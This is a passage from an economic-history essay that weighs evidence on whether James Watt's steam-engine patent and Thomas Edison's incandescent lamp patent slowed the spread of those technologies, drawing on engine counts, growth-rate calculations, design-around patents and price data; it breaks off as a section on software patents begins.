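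Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, argue that the widespread belief that high-pressure steam engines were too dangerous delayed them more than Watt's patent did. Events in the United States, where Watt's British patent had no force, support this argument. The American inventor Oliver Evans was interested in steam carriages by 1787 but had a high-pressure engine running only by 1802, the year Trevithick patented his in Britain. If the patent had been the main obstacle, we might expect Americans to have built such an engine first. The comparison is rough because Evans also had a milling business to run and the United States had less experience building steam engines.

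In 1796, during the lawsuits over Watt's patent, Trevithick was already talking about an engine worked only by the force of steam. He worried that letting the steam escape would waste most of its power, and asked the mathematician Davies Giddy how much he would lose. Giddy told him that the loss was fixed at the pressure of the atmosphere, about 15 pounds per square inch. Compared with an engine that has a perfect condenser, one that releases its steam into the air therefore loses three quarters of the steam's total pressure at 20 pounds per square inch, but only one quarter at 60. An engine without a condenser also saves the power needed to work the condenser's pumps.

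The engines Trevithick built on this principle were cheap and compact, and Cornish mines used them in place of horses to haul up ore. Technics History says that this change began in the early 1800s, but Grace's Guide dates the first of these engines to 1798 and 1799. If those dates are right, Trevithick did not wait for Watt's patent to expire. Selgin and Turner suggest that the patent may even have hastened the development of the high-pressure engine by giving him a reason to do without the condenser. The timing fits, but a small engine that cost less to build would have attracted him even without the patent.

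The patent was a more serious obstacle to engines that combined high pressure with a condenser, because they would have infringed it even on Selgin and Turner's narrow reading. Trevithick built an engine of this kind in about 1812, and it became the standard design for pumping Cornish mines. The patent could have prevented useful experiments with such engines, but it cannot explain the whole delay, because it had expired about twelve years before Trevithick built his.

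Boldrin and Levine also say that Bull, Trevithick and Woolf held back their improvements until the patent expired. That is hard to reconcile with the lawsuits, which arose because Bull's engines were competing with Watt's while the patent was still in force.

### Pickard's crank

In Boldrin and Levine's account, Watt was himself a victim of the patent system, because James Pickard's patent kept him from using the crank until 1794. According to Smiles's *Lives of Boulton and Watt*, Watt had never thought of patenting the crank because he did not believe the law would allow it, and he was furious when someone else patented it.

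Pickard's patent had a smaller effect than this suggests, because Watt's substitute gear did the same job. Boulton and Watt could still sell engines that turned machinery, and by the end of the century factories had become their most important market. Users got a somewhat less efficient gear instead of the crank. They would have lost much more if Watt had found no way around the patent.

### Whether Boulton and Watt refused licences

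The historians' accounts conflict most directly over licensing. Nuvolari and Verbong say that Boulton and Watt refused to license the condenser, which frustrated several Cornish engineers who were working on improvements. The economist Frederic Scherer, a supporter of patents whom Boldrin and Levine quote, concluded that the refusal "clearly retarded the development and introduction of improvements". Bottomley, however, used new archival material to argue that the partners were reluctant to sue and were "ultimately willing to license" other users.

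Both accounts could be correct if they concern different people. The known agreements let mines use particular engines. Buyers of Hornblower's engines paid royalties to Boulton and Watt, although Haber and Lamoreaux do not say who these buyers were, when they paid or at what rate. The National Archives also lists an agreement with Trevithick to pay the premium on a pirate engine at the Ding Dong mine. Scherer was writing about other engine makers, who needed permission to build and improve their own engines, and an agreement that let a mine keep its engine did not give the engineer who built it permission to build another.

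By settling with users, Boulton and Watt let more mines have efficient engines, which limited the patent's harm to adoption. But an engineer with a better design still had no assurance that he could sell it. The agreements with users do not seriously weaken Scherer's conclusion, though proof that the partners had licensed a rival engine maker on affordable terms well before 1800 would.

Bottomley's chapter came out of a project at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The volume's introduction discloses that the project benefited from unrestricted gifts to the institution from InterDigital, Pfizer and Qualcomm, which all own valuable patents. This is a reason to examine his general praise for patents carefully, but the archival documents should be judged on their own merits. Boldrin and Levine are also advocates, since they tell Watt's story at the start of a book against patents.

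### Disagreements about fact and about the counterfactual

Better records could settle some of these disagreements. Test results for Hornblower's engine could show how much coal it saved, and letters or account books could show whether any rival engine maker received a licence. Historians could also establish when Trevithick's first high-pressure engine started work.

How long the patent delayed steam power depends on what would have happened without it, and the two sides do not always have the same alternative in mind. Bottomley mainly aims to refute the claim that the patent blocked later improvements, but he also credits it with stimulating the development and sale of Watt's engine. That second claim depends on whether the engine would have reached the market without a patent. Boldrin and Levine emphasise the years after the engine reached the market, when rivals could have copied and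 improved it. Scherer thought that without a patent Boulton and Watt would have had to earn their profits by making and servicing engines, as they began to do when expiry approached in the late 1790s. This change shows that the business could survive without royalties once it had customers and a proven engine, but not that Boulton would have paid for the early development on those terms.

Langlois cites a calculation by the historian Nick von Tunzelmann that British national income in 1800 would have been only 0.1% lower if Watt had never invented his engine. Wider use of his engine could therefore have added little by then. Boldrin and Levine suggest that the patent may have set back the Industrial Revolution by a decade or two. For that to be true, it must have delayed engines far better than Watt's, and most of the loss must have come after 1800.

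## Counts of steam engines before and after the patent expired

If Watt's patent slowed the adoption of steam power, engine counts should show it. The counts contradict Boldrin and Levine's claim that few engines were built while the patent was in force. The counts can't settle their other claim, that construction took off once the patent expired, because the records are thin for the years just after 1800, which matter most.

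### The Kanefsky and Robey list

In 1980 the historians John Kanefsky and J. Robey published a list of the 2,191 steam engines they could trace in eighteenth-century Britain. *The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain, 1700–1800* (Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann, 2011) uses an updated version with 2,279 entries as its main source. The list gives each engine's date, type, county and industry, but gives horsepower for only some of them.

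The list counts some engines twice, because an owner who moved an engine to a new site could leave two sets of records, and it omits small engines that left no records. Kanefsky's online database, which is open to corrections from other researchers, now records only the first erection of each engine. The list shows when people built engines but not when they scrapped them, so it cannot show how many were working in a given year.

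The updated list includes 479 engines by Boulton and Watt. Jennifer Tann, who went through the firm's papers, put the number at 449. By her count, the firm accounted for about a fifth of the roughly 2,250 engines built by 1800. Most of the others were Newcomen engines, which anyone had been free to copy since 1733.

That comparison understates Watt's share because it includes engines built decades before he sold any. Between 1775 and 1800, Britain gained 616 Newcomen engines and 479 of Watt's, so Watt's made up 44% of the two types. More than half of these buyers still chose the Newcomen design, which was free to use. A mine owner who refused to pay Watt's royalty could install a Newcomen engine and spend more on coal, which limited how much the patent could reduce the adoption of steam engines overall.

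The two types together come to 1,095 engines in 26 years, or about 42 a year, compared with an average of 11 a year between 1734 and 1774. These figures seem inconsistent with Boldrin and Levine's description of the years of Watt's monopoly as a time when few engines were built.

### Horsepower before and after 1800

Boldrin and Levine compare 750 horsepower added a year under the patent with more than 4,000 a year afterwards. The second figure depends on their total of 100,000 horsepower for 1815. Their notes show that they had no figure for that year and instead averaged the totals for 1800 (35,000) and 1830 (about 165,000).

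A quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year is always below the simple average of its starting and ending values at the halfway date, so that average is a poor guess for 1815. If steam power grew at a constant rate between 1800 and 1830, the total for 1815 was √(35,000 × 165,000), or about 76,000 horsepower. On that estimate, Britain added about 2,700 horsepower a year between 1800 and 1815. The simple average of 100,000 implies that growth jumped to 7% a year after 1800 and fell to 3.4% after 1815, but there is no observation for 1815 to support either change.

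It is safer to compare growth rates without the 1815 figure. Steam power in Britain grew from 5,000 to 35,000 horsepower between 1760 and 1800, or 5.0% a year, and from 35,000 to 165,000 horsepower between 1800 and 1830, or 5.3% a year. At the earlier rate, Britain would have had about 150,000 horsepower in 1830, so nearly nine tenths of the increase after 1800 would have happened without any change in the growth rate.

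The totals are uncertain. *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (Bottomley, 2024) reports that later refinements put the 1800 total nearer 40,000 than 35,000, which would mean that growth slowed slightly after the patent expired. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) gives 160,000 rather than 165,000 for 1830, which makes little difference.

A bigger doubt about the 1830 total is that it may be too low, which would strengthen Boldrin and Levine's case. Kanefsky had good evidence for 1800, but he had to interpolate between that and official factory returns, which began in 1838 and covered only textile mills until 1860. Bottomley tested the returns by searching for every stationary engine in Suffolk, a mostly agricultural county. The 1870 return recorded 1,792 horsepower in use there, and he found almost three times as much. His new national total for 1870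 is 60% higher than Kanefsky's. If the 1830 total is too low by the same proportion, it should be about 264,000 horsepower.

| Total in 1800 | Total in 1830 | Growth a year, 1760–1800 | Growth a year, 1800–1830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 165,000 | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| 40,000 | 165,000 | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| 35,000 | 264,000 | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| 40,000 | 264,000 | 5.3% | 6.5% |

The last two rows probably overstate the error. Suffolk had 66 stationary engines in 1850 and about 305 in 1870, so most of the engines missing from the 1870 return were probably built long after 1830. But a real acceleration after 1800 remains possible.

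The first period also mixes years before the patent with years under it. It begins in 1760, nine years before Watt obtained his patent and fifteen before he had a full-sized engine working for a customer. Since engine building sped up so much after 1775, horsepower may well have grown faster than 5% a year while Watt was selling engines, which would make any acceleration after 1800 smaller.

### How quickly each engine spread

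Nuvolari and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to the counts in every county that had at least ten engines of a given type. On average, Newcomen engines, which were not under patent, took 68 years to go from 10% to 90% of their estimated ceiling. The patented Watt engines spread almost four times as fast, taking 18 years.

Part of the reason was that Watt's engine burned less coal. Nuvolari and colleagues also credit Boulton's salesmanship. Local craftsmen built Newcomen engines for nearby customers, but Boulton told Watt in 1769 that making engines for only three counties would not be worth his while. The firm gave customers booklets on how to install and run an engine. It also made horsepower a standard unit, so a cotton spinner who reckoned on one horsepower per hundred spindles could work out what size engine to order. Theorists who defend broad patents expect a patent owner to make this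 kind of effort because the owner will collect the royalties. But a firm without a patent could also have made money by selling good engines all over the country.

The 18-year average is not very reliable. The data stop in 1800, the year the patent expired, so the curves include nothing from after that. In several counties the ceiling, meaning the number of engines the curve eventually reaches, is little more than a guess. Lancashire had 74 Watt engines by 1800, but its curve predicts an eventual 697. Northumberland's estimated ceiling is 57 engines, with a standard error of 64. In counties where engines had been arriving for only a decade or two, the spreading time is also short partly because the record is short.

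In Cornwall, which is better documented, the number of Watt engines levelled off at 56 before 1800, after taking about 15 years to rise from 10% to 90% of that number. The royalty evidently didn't stop Cornish mines from adopting the engine quickly. It could still have reduced the final number by discouraging mines that would have saved too little from the engine. The 15-year figure wouldn't show this, because it measures only how fast the count approached its final level.

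### Coal prices

The gain from Watt's engine depended on what a mine or mill paid for coal. Suppose the engine burns 100 tons less coal a year than a Newcomen engine but costs £15 a year more to install. Where coal costs 20 shillings (£1) a ton, the saving is £100. The owner keeps £67 after paying Watt a third, so the engine is worth having even with the royalty. Where coal costs 4 shillings a ton, the saving is £20, which would cover the extra £15, but only £13 is left after the royalty. A colliery burning coal it could not have sold saves almost nothing, so the engine isn't worth the extra £15 even without a royalty. The patent would therefore have deterred buyers mainly where coal was fairly cheap but not free.

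Nuvolari and colleagues tested how coal prices affected the number of steam engines built between 1775 and 1800. They used 41 counties with known prices and controlled for differences in population, coal output, waterwheels, mills and blast furnaces. Each extra shilling per ton of coal was associated with 0.7 fewer Newcomen engines in a county, but had no clear effect on the number of Watt engines. In a wider sample of 84 counties, those with expensive coal had about 6.2 fewer Newcomen engines and 3.6 fewer Watt engines than similar counties with cheap coal.

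Geography explains much of the slow spread of steam. Newcomen engines clustered around the coalfields, while Watt's also reached parts of the South East that had previously had hardly any steam power. The patent raised the price of the only engine that suited those places, but without Watt's engine most users there would have had no steam power.

### The earlier Savery–Newcomen patent

Newcomen sold his engine under a patent that Thomas Savery had obtained for an earlier steam pump. After Savery died in 1715, a syndicate known as the Proprietors took over the patent and licensed the engine through a network of agents. This patent could slow adoption more than Watt's could, because a mine owner who refused its terms had no other steam engine to buy.

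The Proprietors charged royalties of up to £350 a year. Historians have generally thought that these royalties slowed the engine's spread, and Nuvolari and colleagues find some support for this in the counts. Builders put up 95 engines between 1710 and 1733, or about four a year. After the patent expired, the rate rose to 11 a year.

The comparison has the same weakness as the one for Watt's patent. The midpoints of the two long periods are 32 years apart, so construction had to grow by only about 3% a year to go from four engines a year to 11. Much else changed in the meantime. In Shropshire, ironworks began using engines to keep their waterwheels and furnaces going in dry weather. Engineers who had learned the trade under the Proprietors could now work for themselves. The same method makes Watt's patent look helpful, because construction rose from 11 engines a year before 1775 to at least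 42 a year while Watt was selling his.

A sharper test would compare the few years on either side of 1733. If royalties had been keeping customers away, orders should have jumped soon after the royalties ended. Forty-year averages cannot separate such a jump from gradual growth. Even so, the case that royalties slowed adoption is stronger here than for Watt's patent, because £350 a year was a heavy charge and customers had no royalty-free engine to use instead.

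### Fuel efficiency in Cornwall

Engineers measured an engine's efficiency by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it raised one foot per bushel of coal. *Do Patents Encourage or Hinder Innovation?* (2008), published by the American free-market foundation FEE, treats the duty of Cornish engines as a natural experiment on patents. The best engine had a duty of 10 million in 1772. Watt's first engines reached 18 million in 1777, and his later ones reached 26 million by 1792. The record did not rise again until 1814, when a high-pressure engine reached 55 million. By 1852 the record was 110 million.

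FEE reports that duty rose by 3.8% a year from 1772 to 1813 and by 8.5% a year from 1814 to 1852. Both rates are too high, evidently because FEE divided the total percentage rise by the number of years and ignored compounding. At 8.5% a year, duty would have risen 22-fold in 38 years, but it rose only about fourfold, from 26 million to 110 million. The correct rates are about 2.3% and 3.9%.

The dividing line is also in the wrong place for a test of the patent, which expired in 1800. With the split at 1800, duty grew by 3.5% a year before expiry and 2.8% a year after it, which reverses the ranking. The headline result therefore depends on where the line is drawn. The reversal doesn't show that the patent helped, because the earlier period includes the gain from Watt's own invention. Much of the later growth also came in one jump, from 26 million to 55 million. From 1814 to 1852 duty only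 doubled, which is 1.8% a year.

Records set by the best engine also don't reliably show how ordinary engines performed. The engine that beat Woolf's in the 1824 trial reached 42 million, well below the record set ten years earlier.

The series does show a long standstill that began under the patent and continued after it expired. From 1792 to 1800, the best duty did not improve. This fits the complaint that Boulton and Watt held back improvement by refusing to license rival engineers. But Nuvolari and Verbong describe another lull from 1800 to 1811, when mine owners were so relieved to stop paying the premiums that they neglected their engines. If finished improvements had been waiting for the patent to expire, they should have appeared first in Cornwall, where coal was expensive and the engineers were the most active in Britain.

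The lull ended when the mine managers changed how they shared information. In 1811 a group of them hired Joel Lean, a respected colleague, to report every month on each engine's design, operation and duty. *Lean's Engine Reporter* showed managers which designs worked best. Engineers competed to top the list because mines hired an engineer for each new engine, and a good result brought more work. Around the same time, Trevithick built his high-pressure pumping engine with a condenser. He had patented an earlier engine, but he left others free to copy this one.

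Other Cornish engineers mostly followed his example. Nuvolari and Verbong find that Cornwall accounted for less than 2% of British steam-engine patents between 1750 and 1852, although it led the country in improving engines. They attribute the low share partly to bad memories of Boulton and Watt. John Taylor, a leading mine owner, wrote in 1830 that nobody since Boulton and Watt had made money from improving Cornish engines, so the engineers at least deserved the credit.

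Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, explain when a firm loses little by sharing what it knows with competitors. Suppose mines with old engines produce copper for £80 a ton and mines with new engines for £70. As long as the market still needs copper from the old mines, the price stays near £80. If a mine with a new engine gets its cost down to £65 and tells a neighbour how, both still sell at about £80. This works only if something stops the low-cost mines from expanding until they drive the others out, and the limited amount of ore in each mine would do that.

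Cornwall is good evidence that engineers can improve an existing technology quickly without patents when they have a reason to share. It is weaker evidence about the effect of Watt's patent. The later progress may have required the condenser to be free to use, as it was after 1800, since Trevithick's pumping engine had one. But that was clearly not enough, because there was little progress for the first eleven years.

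### Why Lancashire left the Cornish engine alone

Lancashire cotton mills went decades without adopting the Cornish engine, although they could have copied it without paying anyone. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives several reasons. Coal was much cheaper in Lancashire, so saving it mattered less. The engine cost more to install, and mills needed a dependable source of power. By the early 1830s Cornish improvements were saving mines £84,300 worth of coal a year, but engines of this kind supplied only 5 to 10% of British steam power.

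Mill engines hardly improved in the thirty years after the patent expired. Crafts estimates that one horsepower of steam cost a Manchester-type mill £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830. His figures cover coal, labour, interest and wear, but he does not mention royalties, so a mill that had been paying Watt did save money when the patent expired. But engines did not become cheaper and better, as they should have if the patent had been the main obstacle. The annual cost fell to £13.40 by 1850, after the Lancashire boiler, invented in the early 1840s, made high pressure economic for mills.

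Some of the best evidence against a large delay from the patent is that mill owners still had good commercial reasons to wait after the law stopped restricting the condenser. A much more efficient engine was in use at the other end of the country, and its designer had invited people to copy it.

### Steam's contribution to national income

Even a long delay would have cost Britain little at first, because steam was still a small part of the economy. In 1800 waterwheels supplied 120,000 horsepower, more than three times as much as steam, and steam did not catch up until about 1830. Von Tunzelmann estimated that Watt's engine had added 0.1% to national income by 1800. In the same calculation, he estimated that replacing all of Britain's stationary steam engines, including Newcomen's, would have cost 0.2% of national income.

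Bottomley objects that this calculation used an old count of 1,330 engines, when probably about 2,500 were built. Correcting the count would roughly double the estimate to 0.4%, which is still modest. More fundamentally, he objects that the method assumes water or wind could always have done the same work for more money. He argues from the Suffolk evidence that some users had no substitute for steam. If so, the estimate is too low by an unknown amount. This problem was probably less serious in 1800, when so much of British industry still ran on water.

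Crafts extends the calculation to 1910 and includes railways and steamships. He finds that steam added 0.01 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution was 0.20 points between 1830 and 1850 and peaked at 0.41 between 1850 and 1870.

On these figures, the harm from a delay depends heavily on which period it affected. Losing ten years of steam's contribution would have left output per worker about 0.2% lower at the 1800–1830 rate and about 4% lower at the 1850–1870 rate. The patent could therefore have done serious harm only by postponing the railways and high-pressure mill engines of the mid-century. That is possible if engineers lost years of experience they could never make up. But Crafts attributes the delay to the cost of low-pressure steam, the difficulty of making reliable boilers and a poor scientific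 understanding of heat, and these problems lasted for decades after the patent expired.

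## Edison's lamp patent and the spread of electricity

Historians also disagree about Thomas Edison's electric lamp patent, even though records of prices, sales and patent filings are much fuller for the lamp than for Watt's engine. Merges and Nelson think the patent slowed the improvement of lamps. Katznelson and Howells (2012), in *Inventing-around Edison's incandescent lamp patent*, argue that it led rivals to invent more.

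### What Edison patented

Inventors before Edison had made electric lamps in which thick carbon rods glowed in a partial vacuum, but these lamps burned out within hours. Edison used a carbon filament as thin as a thread. A thin filament has high electrical resistance and draws little current. This let many lamps run side by side on one circuit, and a customer could switch one off without affecting the rest. A filament that thin survives only in a nearly perfect vacuum, so Edison sealed it inside an all-glass bulb, with platinum wires fused through the glass. His lamps lasted about 1,000 hours.

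US patent 223,898, issued in January 1880, had four claims, the numbered statements that define what other people may not copy. Rivals could easily avoid three of them. One, for example, applied only to coiled filaments. The second claim, which was harder to avoid, covered a carbon filament in an all-glass bulb, with the air removed and conductors passing through the glass. A lamp that lacked any one of these features did not infringe that claim.

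### Two years of enforcement

For years Edison's company let rivals copy the lamp. In 1883 its directors thought its competitors were too weak to be worth suing, according to Bright's *The Electric-Lamp Industry* (1949), the standard history. The company sued its largest competitor, the United States Electric Lighting Company, in 1885 and added the filament patent to the case a year later. Judge William Wallace ruled for Edison in July 1891, and an appeals court upheld his decision in October 1892. Between the two rulings, the defendant could continue selling lamps as long as it kept a record of them.

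By then Edison's company had merged with another rival, Thomson-Houston, to form General Electric (GE). Competitors expected GE to offer them licences, but it refused to license anyone and obtained injunctions that closed several lamp factories.

The patent was due to run until January 1897, but under American law at the time, a patent lapsed early if an older foreign patent on the same invention expired. Edison's Canadian patent expired in November 1894, so GE had only about two years to enforce a patent that had existed for almost fifteen.

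### The argument that the patent slowed improvement

Merges and Nelson use the lamp as one of their main examples of a broad patent holding back an industry. They report that after the courts upheld the patent, the Edison interests' share of American lamp sales rose from 40% to 75%. The number of new manufacturers fell from 26 in 1892 to 8 in 1894, and prices declined more slowly than before. They argue that GE had less reason to improve its lamps because it faced less competition.

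They contrast the lamp with two other electrical products, the dynamo, which generates current, and the arc lamp, which makes a very bright light between two carbon rods and suited streets and large halls. The Brush company tried to control both with patents but failed in court, and many firms then entered and competed to improve the designs. Bright's counts fit this contrast. American makers of arc lamps increased from 15 in 1889 to 44 in 1896, while makers of incandescent lamps went from 35 to 33. But Edison's patent expired in 1894, and a price war then drove many lamp makers out of business.

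Katznelson and Howells clearly have better evidence on GE's share of the lamp market than Merges and Nelson, who took most of their evidence on lamps from Bright. Bright gives no source for the rise in GE's share to about three quarters. Katznelson and Howells found sales figures published by GE staff that put the share at about 52% in 1893, when the figures first included Thomson-Houston's lamps, and lower in 1894. Katznelson and Howells also point out that rival makers' lamps needed different sockets. For GE to reach 75%, customers would have had to replace more than a million sockets, then change them back by 1896, when Bright himself puts GE's share at about half.

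### The stopper lamp

Westinghouse, GE's main rival, produced the most successful design-around, the "stopper lamp," and put it on sale two days after the appeal ruling. The bulb had an open neck closed by a separate stopper that held the wires, so it was not made entirely of glass and no conductor passed through the glass. Westinghouse made about 250,000 of these lamps for the Chicago World's Fair of 1893.

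The stopper sometimes leaked, and the lamp was most economical if replaced after about 250 hours. But it used cheap iron wires instead of platinum, and Westinghouse could open a used bulb and fit a new filament. With a rebate for returned lamps, a replacement cost 17 cents. Four replacements would give 1,000 hours of light for 68 cents, while GE charged about 50 cents for a lamp that might last as long. Katznelson and Howells report that the electricity a lamp used over its life cost over $5, more than ten times as much as the lamp. A stopper lamp that used 4% less electricity would therefore have made up the 18-cent difference.

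Westinghouse's filaments saved much more than that, because the company owned a patent on "flashing", a process that coated the filament with extra carbon. GE could not use flashing until that patent expired in 1893. Much of the stopper lamp's appeal came from its filament, which would have worked at least as well in an all-glass bulb. Once Edison's patent expired, Westinghouse went back to sealed bulbs, which held their vacuum better. The stopper, like Watt's substitute for the crank, let a strong competitor stay in the market with a slightly worse product.

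Westinghouse could also use an older design, the stopper lamp, which other inventors had made before Edison's patent. Some smaller firms tried newer ideas and lost in court. Edward Pollard's lamp used powdered silver fused into the glass instead of wires, but a judge noted that Edison had claimed "conductors" of any kind. John Waring filled his bulbs with bromine so that they would not contain a vacuum, but he lost because he had first pumped out the air.

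### Evidence that enforcement encouraged invention

Katznelson and Howells collected 392 American lamp patents filed between 1830 and 1899 and compared each design with Edison's claims. They counted 99 from Edison's side, 103 from other inventors whose designs avoided his claims, and 190 others. They date enforcement from the first ruling, in July 1891. In IPWatchdog's *Thomas Edison and the Consumer Welfare Benefits of Patent Enforcement*, Katznelson reports that filings for non-infringing designs rose from an average of 3 a year before enforcement to 17 a year during it. He also reports that over the enforcement period, lamp prices fell from about 60 cents to 20, the number of active makers nearly doubled, unit sales doubled and GE lost market share.

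The timing is good evidence that the rulings caused the rise in design-arounds. Filings for such designs increased after the first ruling, then came about three times as fast after the appeal. The new designs also worked around particular words in the second claim, which inventors would have had little reason to do without the rulings.

The rulings seem to have changed what inventors worked on more than they increased invention overall. The study's totals imply that inventors filed roughly 20 lamp patents a year between 1878 and the first ruling, and they filed 72 between July 1891 and November 1894, or about 21 a year. If 17 of those 21 were design-arounds, filings for other lamp inventions fell from about 17 a year to 4.

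Merges and Nelson would expect that drop. They would also expect other lamp inventions to recover once the patent expired, but inventors filed only 20 lamp patents of any kind in the next 41 months. The depression that began in 1893 may have discouraged them, or they may have been running out of ways to improve carbon lamps. The drop in filings after expiry suggests that many of the design-arounds had been worth developing only while Edison's patent was in force.

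Some design-around patents had later uses. Alexander de Lodyguine, working for Westinghouse, filed what Katznelson and Howells believe was the first patent to suggest tungsten for lamp filaments. They also counted 607 later citations of 22 design-around patents, but more than 500 were to Nikola Tesla's patents, chiefly the one on the Tesla coil, a high-voltage transformer. Tesla filed that patent in April 1891, before the first ruling, and Katznelson and Howells acknowledge that he did not say he was trying to avoid Edison's claims.

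The number of manufacturers is weaker evidence. Katznelson and Howells take it from Bright, whose figures are as follows.

| Year | New makers | Departures | Makers at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 5 | 8 | 32 |
| 1891 | 10 | 8 | 34 |
| 1892 | 26 | 3 | 57 |
| 1893 | 15 | 14 | 58 |
| 1894 | 8 | 22 | 44 |
| 1895 | 2 | 11 | 35 |

Almost all the growth came in 1892, and the appeal court did not rule until October of that year. During the two years of real enforcement, the number of firms fell from 57 to 44. Bright cautions in a note to the table that injunctions temporarily closed a great many of these firms between 1892 and 1894, so they were not all active. He thinks GE probably had ten or more competitors in production at any one time. Some of those had not designed around the patent. Katznelson and Howells list the Columbia company of St. Louis among the sellers of non-infringing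 lamps, but according to Bright it stayed open because a judge doubted that Edison had invented the lamp first and refused an injunction.

Prices were already falling before GE could enforce the patent. Bright's list prices fell about 13% a year between 1886 and 1892, from $1.00 to 44 cents. They then fell about 25% a year until the patent expired in 1894 and, taking the middle of his range for 1896, about 23% a year over the next two years. The financial panic of 1893 explains some of the faster decline. Bright reports that prices for all types of electrical equipment fell to between a third and a half of their earlier level, and a drop from 60 cents to 20 is within that range. Competition from the stopper lamp probably mattered too, because GE made its first price cut of 1893 in February, soon after Westinghouse's lamp appeared and before the worst of the panic.

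The doubling of sales was not unusual either. By Bright's figures, American lamp sales grew from about 300,000 in 1885 to 12 million in 1896, or 40% a year, which means they doubled about every two years. Between the first ruling and the patent's expiry they took forty months to double, a slower pace, as one would expect in a depression.

Katznelson and Howells have no comparison group, such as a country with similar lamp makers but no court ruling. Their test for whether a patent blocked development is also demanding. They say that if other firms lawfully introduced technical advances, the patent "by definition" did not block those advances. Evidence of such advances can refute a claim that GE stopped all progress, but Merges and Nelson claimed only that the patent slowed it.

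Both authors firmly support strong patents. Katznelson, who runs a technology company, uses the IPWatchdog article to accuse other companies of free-loading on patented inventions. His views do not affect the sales figures, but he and his co-author relied on their own judgment to sort the patents. Their sample of successful and attempted design-arounds includes Pollard's and Waring's lamps, which courts found to infringe. In the published version of the study, *Exclusive Rights Stimulate Design Around* (2021), they conclude that inventing around a patent is not duplicative research. The tungsten patent supports this conclusion, but the stopper that Westinghouse abandoned in 1894 does not.

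The American evidence shows that the patent did not give GE a monopoly or stop lamps from getting cheaper. It does not show whether lamps would have improved faster without the patent.

### Britain, where enforcement lasted longer

In 1883, Edison's British company merged with the company of Joseph Swan, an English inventor of a similar lamp. The new firm, called Ediswan, also bought the British patent on flashing. Ediswan won its first important case in 1886, and its largest remaining competitor, the Brush company, later agreed to stop making lamps until Edison's patent expired in November 1893. The number of British lamp makers fell to seven by 1893, and some of those had temporarily closed.

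Ediswan charged 3 shillings and 9 pence for a standard lamp, while similar lamps cost about a shilling on the Continent. It kept this price almost until the patent expired. Within three years of expiry, manufacturers had introduced nearly fifty new brands in Britain, and the price had fallen to about a shilling. In *Light Bulb*, van Gompel puts the price gap lower, at almost three times, and agrees with Bright that British work on filaments stopped during Ediswan's near-monopoly.

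Katznelson and Howells blame other causes. One was the Electric Lighting Act of 1882, which let local authorities buy out a lighting company after 21 years at a price that excluded goodwill. Investors stayed away until Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888. The number of lamp makers then grew from 11 in 1889 to 14 in 1891. Katznelson and Howells also note that Ediswan relied on several patents. A British trade journal wrote in 1892 that nobody had found a way around the flashing patent, and predicted no real competition until one of Swan's patents expired at the start of 1894.

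The Act is a good explanation for the slow growth of electric lighting before 1888, but it can't explain why lamps still cost nearly four times the Continental price five years later. Katznelson and Howells also end their count of lamp makers in 1891, before the number fell by half. Their argument about the other patents is stronger. Ediswan's price didn't collapse when the flashing patent expired in November 1892, so either Edison's patent or Swan's must have kept it high. Those two expired within weeks of each other, which makes it almost impossible to tell their effects apart.

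Some of the price gap may reflect differences in quality. German manufacturers who met in 1894 agreed that fierce price competition had made many Continental lamps unreliable and short-lived. Bright describes Ediswan's lamps as high-quality, but van Gompel says foreign lamps were often better.

The high price of lamps probably had only a modest effect on the adoption of electric light. If British users paid about as much for electricity as Americans did, running a lamp over its life cost more than 20 shillings. Paying 3 shillings and 9 pence for the lamp instead of 1 shilling would then have raised the total cost of the light by at most 13%. British lamp patents therefore seem to have limited competition more than they limited adoption.

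### The Netherlands, which had no patent law

The Netherlands abolished patents in 1869 and did not grant them again until 1912. Anyone there could make Edison's lamp without permission, and Philips began doing so in 1891. It became one of the largest lamp producers in Europe, and van Gompel attributes the company's founding partly to this freedom.

Philips is a counterexample to Haber and Lamoreaux's view that firms in countries without patents will struggle because foreign owners have no reason to teach them. But the lamp was easier to copy than, say, a steelworks. By 1891 Edison's patent had been public for eleven years, and anyone could buy a lamp and take it apart.

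Dutch law also gave Philips no rights abroad. Like other Continental lamp makers, Philips depended heavily on exports, and British patents kept Continental lamps out of Britain until the patents expired. In France and Germany, mixed court rulings had left the market fairly open even though both countries granted lamp patents. The German firm AEG grew into a major lamp producer while holding Edison's German patent. The absence of patents helped Philips start, but one company's success does not show that Dutch households or factories adopted electricity any sooner.

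### Why factories were slow to use electricity

The price of lamps was evidently not the main obstacle to electric light in American homes. Edison's patent expired in 1894, and lamps cost around 20 cents from 1895. Yet the economic historian Paul David reported in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899.

Factories adopted electricity just as slowly. In 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share did not pass half until around 1920, about forty years after the first central power stations opened.

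David's explanation starts with the typical factory building, which had several floors and so kept the shafts from its central engine short. Owners who tried electricity usually kept this layout and used a motor to turn a shaft for a group of machines. The main savings came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the others.

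To get these savings, an owner often had to build a new factory, which made little sense while the old one still worked well. Architects and engineers also had to learn to design for the new system, and electricity had to become cheaper. Expanding industries switched first because they were building new plants anyway. American manufacturing productivity did not accelerate until the 1920s, and David attributed about half of that acceleration to the growth of electric motors.

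None of this depended on Edison's patent, which covered one component of a system that also included dynamos, cables, transformers and motors. A patent on one component can slow the spread of the whole system if users need that component and it makes up a large part of the cost. The lamp was a small part of the cost of lighting, and a factory could run its motors without buying any lamps.

Tesla's patents on the alternating-current motor were more relevant to factories than Edison's lamp patent. Westinghouse bought Tesla's alternating-current patents for $1 million plus a royalty of $1 per horsepower. The main motor patents dated from 1888 and ran for seventeen years, so they could have raised the price of motors until 1905. They may have delayed the first factories to switch to electric motors, but most of the growth in electric power came after the patents expired, when owners were still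 waiting for their old buildings and steam engines to wear out.

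## Patents in the software industry

American courts changed the rules on patenting software several times between 1972 and 2014, so economists can compare firms before and after a change, and compare affected firms with unaffected ones. Historians studying Watt's and Edison's patents have only a few court rulings and expiry dates to work with.

### How American law changed

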